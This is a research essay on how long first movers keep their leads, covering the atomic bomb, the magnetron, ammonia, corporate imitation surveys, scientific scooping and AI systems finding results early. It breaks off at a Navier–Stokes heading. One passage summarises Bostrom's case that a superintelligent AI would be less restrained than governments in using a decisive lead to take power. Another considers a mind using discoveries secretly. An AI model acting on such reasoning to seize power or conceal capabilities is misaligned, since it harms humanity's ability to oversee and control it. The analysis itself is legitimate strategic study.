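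Better evidence about demand comes from Sweden, where Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard read about Babbage's first engine and completed a smaller one in 1853. They sold it to an observatory in Albany, New York, and Britain's General Register Office bought a copy, but almost nobody else wanted one. Anyone who had built Babbage's engine in 1849 would have been well over a century ahead of the museum but only about four years ahead of the Scheutz machine, which did much the same job, so the lead would have been worth very little.

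### Measuring the delay

Nobody seems to have published a systematic estimate of the delay between a discovery becoming possible and someone making it. One reason, according to Kostoff, is that nobody knows how many discoveries are possible in a given body of literature. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text* adds that anyone with a reliable way of finding such discoveries would do better to use it than to publish it. Glänzel, in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, maintains that papers with little early impact that later prove important are rare, but this applies only to published results, not to results that nobody has looked for.

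A sound study would choose its discoveries without knowing whether they were late, perhaps by drawing patents and papers at random. For each one, specialists would date every material, instrument and piece of knowledge it needed, and find out who had tried and failed. They would record when a working version became possible separately from when an affordable one did. Where they could, they would reproduce the result with the methods available at the earlier date. They would also have to allow for discoveries that are possible now but haven't been made, because the longest delays are the least likely to have ended.

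*How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text* describes how Tshitoyan and colleagues looked for materials that turn heat into electricity by analysing 3.3 million abstracts with software that learns which words appear in similar contexts. For each year from 2001 to 2018, they used only earlier abstracts to rank materials by how closely the contexts of their names matched those of the word "thermoelectric". The top 50 were on average eight times as likely as a random material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. Three of the top five for 2009 later gave good results.

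The yearly cut-off removes much of the hindsight, and AI systems that combine existing literature make tests like this easier to run. But this test measures whether people went on to study a material, not whether it was useful. It also can't confirm a promising material that nobody has tried yet.

### How long a head start the cases allow

| Result | Longest delay | Shortest delay | Gap between independent discoverers |
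|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination in bacteria | 38 years, from 1908 | 9 years, from the failed attempt of 1937 | Small, since Lederberg and Tatum took it up at about the same time |
| Fish oil for Raynaud's | About 8 years, from 1978 | None, if the earlier papers already contained the idea | At most about 2 years |
| Gene editing with CRISPR | 25 years, from 1987 | 4 years, from 2008 | About 2 months |
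| Pedals on a two-wheeler | About 45 years, from 1817 | 22 years, if the claim for 1839 is true | Unclear |

Even the shorter estimates of the delay for bacteria and CRISPR are many times the gap between discoverers, so a head start of several years on such results is credible, and one of a decade or two is possible. The fish oil case shows that an apparent delay can disappear on closer inspection. People wrote about all these cases because the discoveries seemed late, so the cases can't be used to estimate an average delay.

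Crawford thinks delays of several decades have become much rarer, because several funded teams now pursue a new possibility as soon as it becomes clear. That would do less to shorten delays for results like bacterial recombination, which people had wrongly ruled out. Better judgement would help most with those results, whereas a missing material or instrument would hold back any researcher until someone made it.

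A superior mind would also find a backlog of discoveries that people could already have made. Suppose that 50 useful results come within reach every year, and that people find half of them after two years and the other half after 40. At any moment, 50 of the quick results and 1,000 of the slow ones are still unfound, and people will take another 19 years on average to find them. Slow results are half of those that come within reach each year but 95 per cent of the backlog. A mind that could recognise even a tenth of the backlog would have about a hundred results at the start. These numbers are invented, but slow results will be overrepresented in the backlog whenever delays vary a lot.

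It would keep them for that long only if it could use them without revealing them. The cotton gin, another of Crawford's late inventions, was a wooden box with a wire mesh and a toothed drum. Once plantation owners knew the idea, they built their own copies by hand, and Eli Whitney lost most of the royalties on his patent.

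## Weapons and industrial processes reached first by one country

A country that uses a new weapon shows its rivals that the weapon works, so they know what to aim for. Most of the leads in this section therefore ended when rivals caught up with help from spies, captured equipment or hired engineers, so these leads were shorter than they would have been had the rivals worked unaided. The important facts about each lead are who else was close, how long it lasted, how well the leader kept its secret, what the leader gained, and what ended the lead.

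### The atomic bomb

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium atoms can split. Scientists in Germany, France, the Soviet Union, Japan, Britain and the United States independently realised that a bomb might be possible, according to Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*. The idea was an extreme case of multiple discovery, but only the United States built a bomb during the war. It approved the project mainly on the basis of calculations, before anyone had produced a chain reaction. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people, most of them construction workers or building operators. Many of its scientists feared that Germany was ahead, but the Germans never got a reactor to work.

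The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed 49 months later, on 29 August 1949. The secret had leaked from the start. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory from 1944, later admitted to MI5, Britain's security service, that he had spied for the Soviets since 1942. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at the same laboratory, also gave them the bomb's design.

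Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb only after Hiroshima, in August 1945, although the Soviet Union already had stolen information about the American work. According to a Carnegie Corporation article (1995) about the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, could not tell his colleagues where this information came from, so he suggested promising ideas in seminars and let them do the research themselves. Stalin and his ministers knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency, even when the Americans were about to test a bomb. A KGB officer attributed this to the doubts of Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief.

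Most estimates of the time that spies saved the Soviet bomb project fall between one and two years. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) recounts an interview in which Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the project, said they could have saved one to two years at most, since the reactors, the plutonium and the explosives all had to be made in the Soviet Union. History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* treats two years as a conservative figure. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, although Soviet designers already had a lighter and more powerful design, which they tested in 1951. If the spies saved one to two years, the American monopoly would have lasted five to six years without them. Nobody can say how long it would have lasted if the Americans had also kept the bomb's existence secret.

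The United States badly misjudged the length of its nuclear lead. The historian Michael Gordin describes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* how scientists, generals and politicians all failed to predict the date of the first Soviet atomic test. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, spoke of it being twenty years away. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb* reports that the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date only weeks before the test. The Americans learned of the test when a filter on a weather plane caught radioactive dust. It was their 112th such alert, and the previous 111 had all come from natural causes.

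### Why four years of monopoly did not bring world domination

The United States had very few atomic bombs at first. It had used both of its finished ones against Japan, and according to the military affairs website Sandboxx, the core for a third was on its way. In September 1945 American air planners estimated that they would need at least 123 bombs for a war with the Soviet Union. The stockpile was about nine in mid-1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The military stored the early bombs in pieces, and about 40 people needed two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them, and those needed bases in Europe or Asia to reach Soviet cities.

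In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, or seriously hinder its army's advance into western Europe. On this estimate, the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage even at the end of its atomic monopoly.

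The atomic bombs helped to end the war with Japan, though historians dispute how much. In peacetime, the American monopoly on them was less useful than one might expect. It did not stop communist governments from taking control of eastern Europe, or the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. The United States responded by flying in food and coal. It also sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb.

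The United States was short of bombs partly by choice. In July 1945 Groves expected production to reach seven a month by December. At that rate the United States would have built another 210 by mid-1948, four times the stockpile it actually had. Instead, production slowed, many scientists left Los Alamos, and the armed forces sent most of their men home.

American leaders had also thought about attacking first. The military historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread and influenced planning after 1945. But striking first went against a strong American ideal, so its supporters were often cryptic about it. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were more direct. According to Bostrom, both advocated launching or threatening a first strike.

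The political scientist George Quester makes the fullest case, in *Nuclear Monopoly*, that the United States could have done more with its monopoly. He asks why it did not use its crude early bombs to prevent a later war in which both sides would have hydrogen bombs. He objects to the assumption that the United States "of course" would never have considered this, and to the idea that a threat of destruction has to be mutual. Reviewing the book in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell says that Quester examines every hypothesis for why the United States did not exploit the monopoly through threats or war, and notes that Quester saw a taboo on the use of nuclear weapons in a later book.

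Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one. He writes that the government could have tried to make it permanent by building bombs as fast as possible and threatening to destroy the industry behind any foreign nuclear programme, or by offering to give up its nuclear monopoly in exchange for a strong international body that would stop anyone else from getting the bomb. The United States proposed a version of the second approach in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology, and no great power could have vetoed the punishment of violators. Stalin expected the Soviet Union to be outvoted and rejected the plan.

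Threatening the Soviet Union would have required an arsenal that the United States did not have in 1946 or 1947, and building one would have taken much of the time available. Wartime production rates might have made the threat credible by 1948, but leaders who expected to stay ahead until 1953 or later had little reason to hurry. Nobody could be sure that Stalin would give in, either.

Bostrom also gives general reasons why people may not use such a lead. Most governments would not risk everything they have for a chance of gaining much more. Some follow rules that forbid certain acts whatever the benefit. They are uncertain how a seizure of power would turn out, and conspirators have to fear that a smaller group among them will push out the rest. Nuclear conquest would have killed an almost unthinkable number of people.

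He argues that many of these reasons would apply less to a superintelligent AI. More resources might always help it achieve its goals, it might foresee the outcome better, and it would have no rival factions if it were a single unified agent. A country would also be far more tempted to disarm all others if its lead were large enough to do so without killing anyone. The American lead was much smaller than that, so the history of 1945 to 1949 is better evidence about modest leads than about enormous ones.

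### The thermonuclear bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A thermonuclear, or hydrogen, bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse light ones and can be hundreds of times as powerful. Fuchs attended an April 1946 meeting at Los Alamos on the latest ideas for a hydrogen bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). On 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs signed a confession, President Truman directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb.

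Klaus Fuchs could give the Soviets only what the Americans knew, and the American hydrogen bomb design of 1946 would not have worked. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in early 1951, and Soviet physicists reached much the same idea in early 1954, apparently on their own. Part of the idea was in a 1946 proposal by Fuchs and John von Neumann, which Fuchs gave to the Soviets in 1948, but they took six more years to find the full solution. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, points out that limited computing also slowed the work.

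The device the United States tested in November 1952 was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it weighed more than 70 tonnes and no plane could have dropped it. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a weaker bomb, of a different design, that a plane could carry, and in November 1955 it tested a full two-stage bomb like the American one. The American lead was therefore nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test one counts.

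| Country | First atomic test | First successful two-stage thermonuclear test | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 years |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 years |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 years |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 years |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 years |

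Every country after the United States knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but France still took longer than the Americans to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Governments kept the central idea secret until the late 1970s. French physicists worked it out only in 1967, and a hint from a British scientist reportedly confirmed that they were right. China tested a hydrogen bomb more than a year before France, despite testing its first atomic bomb four years after France did. Catch-up time evidently depends not only on knowing that something can be done, but also on how high a priority a government gives the work and whether its scientists find the right idea.

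The lead in hydrogen bombs gave the United States little advantage by itself, since the country already had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union. Both countries could drop hydrogen bombs from planes by the end of 1955.

### The cavity magnetron

A cavity magnetron is a vacuum tube that produces powerful radio waves a few centimetres long. Radar that uses such short waves can form a narrow beam with an aerial small enough for an aircraft and detect smaller objects. On 21 February 1940, John Randall and Harry Boot at the University of Birmingham got 400 watts at a wavelength of 9.8 centimetres from an experimental magnetron. This was about a hundred times the power previously available in Britain at that wavelength (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, 2013, *The Cavity Magnetron*).

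Several other teams had the same idea. Arthur Samuel developed a four-cavity magnetron at Bell Laboratories in 1934, according to *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron* (Redhead, 2001). In Leningrad, Alekseev and Malairov reached 300 watts at 9 centimetres in 1936 and 1937, but could not get more without burning out the cathode, the part that emits electrons. They published in Russian in April 1940, and an English translation followed in 1944 (Burman, 2012). In Japan, Shigeru Nakajima's team produced 500 watts at 10 centimetres in April 1939, almost a year before Birmingham, but worked under military secrecy. When Nakajima saw the British magnetron in a London museum in 1953, he at first could not tell it from his own.

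Randall and Boot knew of none of this. Their lead came largely from the work of Eric Megaw at the General Electric Company in Wembley, who turned their laboratory device into one that a factory could make. Megaw knew the French work well, and on 6 May 1940, days before the Germans broke through the French lines, Maurice Ponte brought him samples of a French magnetron with a better cathode. Megaw put the French cathode into the British tube, which soon produced 15 kilowatts and by September produced 100 kilowatts.

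Britain lacked the industry to exploit the magnetron alone, so in the autumn of 1940 a mission under Sir Henry Tizard took one of the secret devices to the United States. American engineers used it in more than 150 new types of radar between 1941 and 1944. By the end of the war, British, American and Canadian factories had made well over a million magnetrons, according to the Imperial War Museums. Blanchard et al. estimate that the resulting lead over German radar was two to three years.

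Magnetron radar helped the Allies win the Battle of the Atlantic. Aircraft equipped with it could find submarines on the surface at night, and German crews could not at first detect its signals. But in the spring of 1943, when German submarine losses soared, the Allies also had more long-range aircraft, more escort ships and better codebreaking, so the magnetron alone cannot be credited with the victory.

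Germany could have had centimetre-wave radar earlier. Bernard Lovell, who led work on the British bombing radar H2S, told Web of Stories that a German report of 1943 described the captured British magnetron as a copy of a Russian patent. The report showed that engineers at the German company Telefunken already knew the principle. But in November 1942 German officials had closed the laboratories working on centimetre waves because they believed targets would reflect too little of the signal back to the radar. The German Air Ministry confirmed the decision in January 1943.

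British fears that the magnetron would be captured over enemy territory also limited its use. Lovell calculated that this concern delayed his equipment by six months, though he doubted that it made much difference. H2S went into use at the end of January 1943, and within days a Stirling bomber carrying a set crashed near Rotterdam.

*The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) follows the German response through the minutes of the committee that ran it, which first met on 22 February. By mid-March engineers had apparently made and tested a copy of the magnetron, and on 1 June they showed the committee the first copy of the radar set, which needed a couple more days of wiring. Copying the tube took about six weeks, and copying the set took four months. In late June Germany was producing five magnetrons a week. By September bombing had destroyed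 the workshop that made most of them, and the fallback plan was to make up to five a month. Bauer blames the bombing and a shortage of engineers, not a lack of ability.

The Germans had more success with a cheaper response, a receiver called Naxos that could detect the British radar. Workers were building four receivers a day by hand while copies of the radar were still months away. Rivals may be able to weaken a technology without matching it, which can end part of the leader's advantage early.

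### Synthetic ammonia

Plants and explosives both need nitrogen in a usable, or *fixed*, form. Air is mostly nitrogen, but nitrogen gas hardly reacts with anything. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world depended on nitrate deposits in Chile that would run out, and he urged chemists to fix nitrogen from the air, so the problem was famous well before anyone solved it.

Several people came close to making ammonia directly from nitrogen and hydrogen. In France, Henry Le Chatelier gave up in 1901 after an explosion. Wilhelm Ostwald also failed. Walther Nernst studied the reaction under pressure in 1907. Fritz Haber demonstrated a working method in 1909, and the German company BASF assigned Carl Bosch to scale it up for industry. Bosch designed vessels that could withstand hot hydrogen at very high pressure, while his colleague Alwin Mittasch ran thousands of tests to find a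 cheap catalyst. BASF's plant at Oppau began production in September 1913.

Other ways of fixing nitrogen were already in commercial use. Norwegian plants had been passing air through electric arcs since 1905, and factories in several countries made cyanamide, a nitrogen compound, from calcium carbide. Both methods used far more electricity than BASF's.

The ammonia process mattered most after August 1914, when the British blockade cut Germany off from Chile. The army had planned for a short war and did not have enough nitrate for a long one. By May 1915 Bosch's engineers were turning Oppau's ammonia into nitric acid for explosives, and in 1917 BASF opened a much larger plant at Leuna. Historians often credit the process with letting Germany fight for years longer than it otherwise could have. This is plausible, but cyanamide and ammonia from coke ovens also supplied much of the country's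 nitrogen, especially at first. Explosives took nitrogen that farmers needed, so food ran short. Germany was still the only country with a working ammonia industry when it lost the war.

BASF's rivals could read its patents but still needed years to catch up, because the patents left out much of what a builder had to know. In 1918 the American government finished a plant in Alabama based on a version of the process, but it never worked properly, although a cyanamide plant nearby did. After the war the French negotiated for BASF's help, and a British company bought information from two engineers who had worked at Oppau but did not begin large-scale production until 1924. Georges Claude in France and Luigi Casale in Italy developed their own versions, which were in use by the early 1920s. BASF's lead lasted about eight years, twice as long as the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, even though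 its competitors knew from the start that the process worked.

### Bostrom's table of races

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses six races between the United States and the Soviet Union to estimate how far ahead a leading project is likely to be. He calls his figures for the lags very approximate.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | United Kingdom, 1952 |
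| Thermonuclear bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months | United Kingdom, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | United Kingdom, 1968 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | United Kingdom, 1979 |

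He concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. He notes that rivals often benefited from spying and public information, that a demonstration encourages others, and that fear of falling behind makes them work harder. He expects some lag to remain however closely rivals watch each other, because a project that has chosen a worse approach may need many months to switch.

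Lags used to be much longer. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans learned to make porcelain only in the eighteenth century, over a thousand years after the Chinese. Bostrom thinks lags have shortened as knowledge has spread faster. But he warns that a large lead is not always easier to erode than a small one, because a follower that falls too far behind may not be able to understand or use what the leader is doing.

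Several of the six lags depend on which event counts as the achievement. The 36-month lag for the thermonuclear bomb fits the Soviet test of November 1955, although the table gives 1953. Alan Shepard flew 23 days after Yuri Gagarin but did not go into orbit, and the first American to do so followed Gagarin by ten months. The missile dates seem to mark entry into service. By first successful long-range flight, the Soviet Union led by about 15 months. The lags still range from a few months to a few years after all these changes, but the average of about 26 months means little.

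### Results that no state was racing for

Bostrom's table covers only things that two superpowers both wanted and could see coming. Their lags probably understate those for results that only one side thought of. Suppose that the leader needs time $L$ for a project, and that its rival starts $s$ later and needs time $R$. The leader is then ahead by

$$s+R-L.$$

Both superpowers announced satellite plans in the summer of 1955, so $s$ was almost zero. The Soviet Union took about 26 months to launch one and the United States about 30, a lag of four months. A researcher who needed no time at all, which is impossible when building a rocket, would have been 30 months ahead of the Americans.

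The Manhattan Project took about 35 months from August 1942 to build an atomic bomb. The Soviet crash programme started 36 months later, in August 1945, and took 48 months. The lag was therefore $36+48-35=49$ months, mostly because of the late start. If a rival starts in earnest only when it sees the finished product, its delay in starting, $s$, equals the leader's development time, $L$. The lead then equals the rival's development time, $R$, however fast the leader was. The American monopoly lasted about four years, roughly the time the Soviet Union needed to build a bomb once it started in earnest.

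If nobody foresees a result and the leader hides it, the time it stays secret adds to the lead. Cryptographers at IBM kept one method of attacking ciphers to themselves for about sixteen years, far outside Bostrom's range. Lists of races rarely include such results because nobody else was competing to reach them.

The table also leaves out leads that have not ended or took decades to end. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, and no other country has done so. Its F-117 stealth aircraft entered service in 1983, and no other country had a stealth combat aircraft in service until China's J-20, around 2017. Both superpowers could have seen the value of stealth, and a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, published part of the theory behind it in Moscow in 1962. The US Air Force translated his work in 1971.

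States race for technologies they expect to matter in a conflict, so the best-known leads are mostly in weapons. This selection can also make leads seem more important than they usually are. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, but this did not change the balance of power, and every developed country now has it.

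## What companies and scientists gain from being first

Companies get ahead of one another far more often than countries race for weapons, and since the 1980s economists have asked many companies how long their leads last. Most of these surveys measure how long rivals take to catch up on a product they already know about. Economists also asked how companies protect their leads, and the answers help explain why some short leads are worth a lot and others almost nothing.

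### How quickly rivals learn and copy

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to study how fast technical information leaks out of companies. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and generally knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year.

A rival that knows how a product works still needs time and money to copy it. A 1981 study by Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner examined the legal imitation of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Competitors had already copied 34 of them, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitators needed on average about 65 per cent of the innovator's money and 70 per cent of its time,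 counting from the start of applied research to the first sale. But for about half of the products, the imitator needed either less than 40 per cent of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator did. One product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to invent, often because the innovator had know-how that its patents did not reveal. Even so, competitors copied 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years.

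These figures give a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. Suppose a firm takes three years to develop a product and a rival needs 70 per cent as long, or 2.1 years. If the rival hears about the project after 18 months and starts at once, it reaches the market about seven months behind. If it starts only when the product goes on sale, it is 2.1 years behind. A firm that developed the same product in one year would have it on sale before the news leaked and would get the full 2.1-year lead, but developing it even faster would not lengthen that lead.

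Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. They asked how long it would take to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to have a significant effect on the market. The table shows the number of lines of business with each median answer for new products.

| New product | A year or less | 1 to 3 years | More than 3 years | Timely copying not possible |
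|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, unpatented | 85 | 39 | 5 | 0 |
| Typical, patented | 44 | 72 | 10 | 3 |
| Major, unpatented | 25 | 89 | 13 | 2 |
| Major, patented | 8 | 64 | 48 | 9 |

Managers surveyed by Levin and colleagues most often said that competitors would need one to three years to copy a major product, which is about as long as the superpowers' leads over each other in the Cold War. They usually thought that only three to five firms could copy a major innovation at all, compared with six to ten for a typical one.

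These findings are the informed opinions of managers, and the survey left out companies without publicly traded shares, so it missed most start-ups. Citations suggest that ideas spread more slowly. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found that the most common lag before one firm cited another's technology was 4.8 years. For scientific papers it was 3.3 years between firms and about three years between universities. These lags are probably longer than Mansfield's because a firm can cite an idea only after finishing some work of its own.

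### How companies protect a lead

Levin and his co-authors also asked managers to rate ways of protecting an innovation from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Cohen, Nelson and Walsh repeated much of the survey with 1,478 industrial laboratories in 1994, and published the results in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). Instead of a rating, they asked each laboratory for what percentage of its recent innovations each method had been effective.

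| Method | Levin and colleagues, products | Levin and colleagues, processes | Cohen and colleagues, products | Cohen and colleagues, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.41 | 5.11 | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents that prevent copying | 4.33 | 3.52 | 35% | 23% |
| Sales and service | 5.59 | 4.55 | 43% | 31% |

Both surveys found that being early protects a new product better than a patent does. Managers told Levin and his co-authors that the main weakness of patents was that competitors could legally "invent around" them. Drugs were the chief exception, with a score of 6.5 for product patents, because a company can easily show that a rival is selling the same molecule. The firms in Mansfield's study thought that patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months for about half of their innovations, but by four years or more for about 15 per cent.

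The surveys give different results on secrecy. For a fair comparison, Cohen and colleagues used only the large firms in their own survey and matched 33 industries across the two surveys. Secrecy was among the two most effective ways to protect products in none of these industries in 1983, but in 24 of them in 1994. The researchers don't know why. The new wording may explain part of the change, but a 1995 pilot survey of 236 firms by the National Science Foundation used a scale more like the old one and also placed secrecy close behind lead time. In Japan, however, managers who answered the same questions as the Americans rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods. The effectiveness of secrecy in protecting a lead evidently depends on the country and the period as well as the technology.

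### What scooped scientists lose

Academic scientists compete mainly for credit, so they usually want to publish quickly. The best measure of what they gain by being first comes from structural biology, where the Protein Data Bank usually keeps a team's finished structure private for two to six months before publication. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which a second team deposited the same or a nearly identical structure before the first team's became public. The second team therefore finished its work without seeing the first team's, and was typically only months behind.

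Being scooped did moderate harm. Scooped projects were 2.6 per cent less likely to reach publication, and their papers were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. They received 21 per cent fewer citations, so the loser got 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations. Most of that difference came from the journals, since it fell to 4 per cent when Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal. Scooped scientists' later work also received about 20 per cent fewer citations, and the loss was larger for novices.

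Scientists expect being scooped to be much more common and more damaging than it is. The 822 structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 per cent, when it was about 3 per cent. They expected a scooped paper to get 59 per cent fewer citations than the winning paper and to have a 67 per cent chance of publication, compared with 85 per cent in the data.

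According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* (2025), fear of being scooped led teams to deposit the proteins that attracted the most competition two months sooner than less important ones, and their results were of lower quality.

Reputation can matter more than being first. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65 per cent of the citations to the two papers, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46 per cent.

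The penalty for being scooped would probably be larger if the gap were longer. Papers scooped before submission to a top journal were rarely, if ever, accepted there. Teams scooped after beginning experiments but before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to deposit one than teams scooped after depositing. They used some of that time to add structures and further analysis of the protein's function. The penalty may also differ in other fields. A second paper is easier to do without in structural biology because a protein has one correct shape, but experimental scientists may value a confirmation more than mathematicians value a second proof.

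### The telephone patent

Alexander Graham Bell gained far more from an even shorter lead over Elisha Gray, who filed on the same day. The examiner at first held up Bell's application because it seemed to conflict with Gray's caveat, then let it proceed after the office's records showed that Bell's had arrived earlier in the day. Gray could still have argued that he had the idea first, but on his lawyer's advice he did not do so at that point. The office issued Bell's patent on 7 March 1876, three days before Bell first managed to send an intelligible sentence by telephone.

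Bell's patent lasted 17 years. Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, was much larger than Bell's company and already had wires across the country. It soon entered the telephone business with equipment designed by Gray and Thomas Edison. Bell's company sued, and in 1879 Western Union agreed to leave the business in return for a share of Bell's rental income. The Supreme Court upheld Bell's patents in 1888 by a single vote. After the main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the market, and by 1907 they had about half of the country's telephones.

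Bell's patent would have lasted 17 years even if Gray's lawyer had filed a year later or never, so the size of the reward depended on patent law and hardly at all on the length of Bell's lead. Without a patent, a lead of a few hours would have been worthless against Western Union. The races in structural biology were also close, but journals and readers divided the credit almost evenly, while the patent office gave one inventor the right to exclude everyone else.

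### What makes a lead valuable

The value of being early depends on whether the leader can exclude its rivals, how much imitation costs them, and what the leader can build before they catch up. A patent on a drug matters because other companies could otherwise copy the molecule cheaply. Complicated products can be safe from imitation without a patent. Levin and his co-authors found that patents were relatively ineffective in guided missiles and some kinds of industrial machinery, but copying was still very expensive.

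A company can profit from an early start even if rivals soon have the same product. Across industries, the time needed to copy an innovation was almost unrelated to how highly managers rated lead time as protection, with correlations below 0.15. Levin and his co-authors explain that by the time rivals catch up, the first company has already learned to make the product more cheaply. In the 1994 survey, industries that relied on lead time also tended to rely on their sales, service and manufacturing. A year's lead is worth more to a company that uses it to build factories and find customers.

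Most innovators keep only part of the benefit. Mansfield and his co-workers estimated the returns on 17 industrial innovations, most of ordinary importance. The median annual return was 25 per cent for the innovating firm and 56 per cent for society, because customers and other firms gained too.

### Why companies are a poor guide to a secretive leader

A company usually has to reveal an innovation to make money from it. It advertises a new product and sells it to anyone who will pay, including competitors who want to take it apart. Managers in the 1983 survey thought secrecy worked better for processes than for products, since processes can stay inside a factory. A leader that used its discoveries only to improve its own research would be like a firm that has new processes and sells nothing.

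Levin and his co-authors also asked how firms learn about a competitor's new product. Independent research scored highest (5.00 out of 7), followed by taking the product apart (4.83) and licensing it (4.62). The other methods were hiring the competitor's researchers, talking to its employees, reading its patents, and following publications and technical meetings. A leader that sold and published nothing, and whose staff never left, would close off nearly all of these except independent research. Rivals would then have to rediscover its results, which could take much longer than the one to three years that managers estimated for copying. They could still steal the results, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb.

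The surveys also ask about one innovation at a time. A leader that made more innovations a year than its few capable rivals could copy would keep extending its lead in ideas, even if each copy took them two years or less. No company in the surveys seems to have been in this position, since competing firms have researchers of broadly similar ability.

Companies compete under laws that limit what a leader can do with its lead. A patent holder has to publish its invention and loses its exclusive right after a fixed term, and a company may not sabotage a competitor's laboratory. A leader that ignored such laws could use its lead to stop its rivals' research. But it would also lose the patent protection that made Bell rich, because no court would stop others from copying whatever they could see. Governments that felt threatened might also seize or steal what a company would have had to license.

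## Results found early by AI systems

In 2025 an AI system proposed the answer to a microbiology question that a laboratory had solved but not yet published. In 2026 other systems produced proofs for several problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. These cases are fairly direct tests of how early AI can reach results that people were also seeking. Judging how much earlier requires knowing what information the system had and how close other researchers were to the same result.

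### Bacteria and enzymes

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. It runs several copies of the Gemini language model, which propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. One test came from José Penadés's laboratory at Imperial College London, which studies a kind of *phage-inducible chromosomal island*. This is a stretch of bacterial DNA that spreads with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The islands make their own protein shell but need a phage's tail to enter a new cell. Most phages infect only a few kinds of bacteria, yet the same islands appear in very different species. Penadés's group had found that this happens because the shells can attach to the tails of many different phages, and the tail determines which bacteria an island can enter.

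Penadés's group had not yet published its explanation when it gave the system some background and asked how the islands had spread so widely. Two days later, the system returned five hypotheses and ranked the correct one first. Penadés said having this hypothesis at the start would have saved his group years of work.

Much of the answer was already in print. In 2023 the group had published a paper showing that the islands take tails from phages, and the system had access to it. At the time, the researchers thought an island could take tails only from phages in the same cell. Penadés later acknowledged that all the pieces had been public, though in different places. The system had combined published findings, as Swanson did by hand with fish oil. It also started with a precise question from someone who knew that the question had a good answer.

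Imperial already had the result, so the system had no head start. If someone had asked the system the same question as soon as the 2023 paper came out, it would have produced the hypothesis at most about two years before Imperial made its own public. Somebody would still have had to test it in bacteria.

The second case from biology is less clear. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude was not ahead of the group, and some of what looked like the model's insight may have been the group's work.

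### The Navier–Stokes equations

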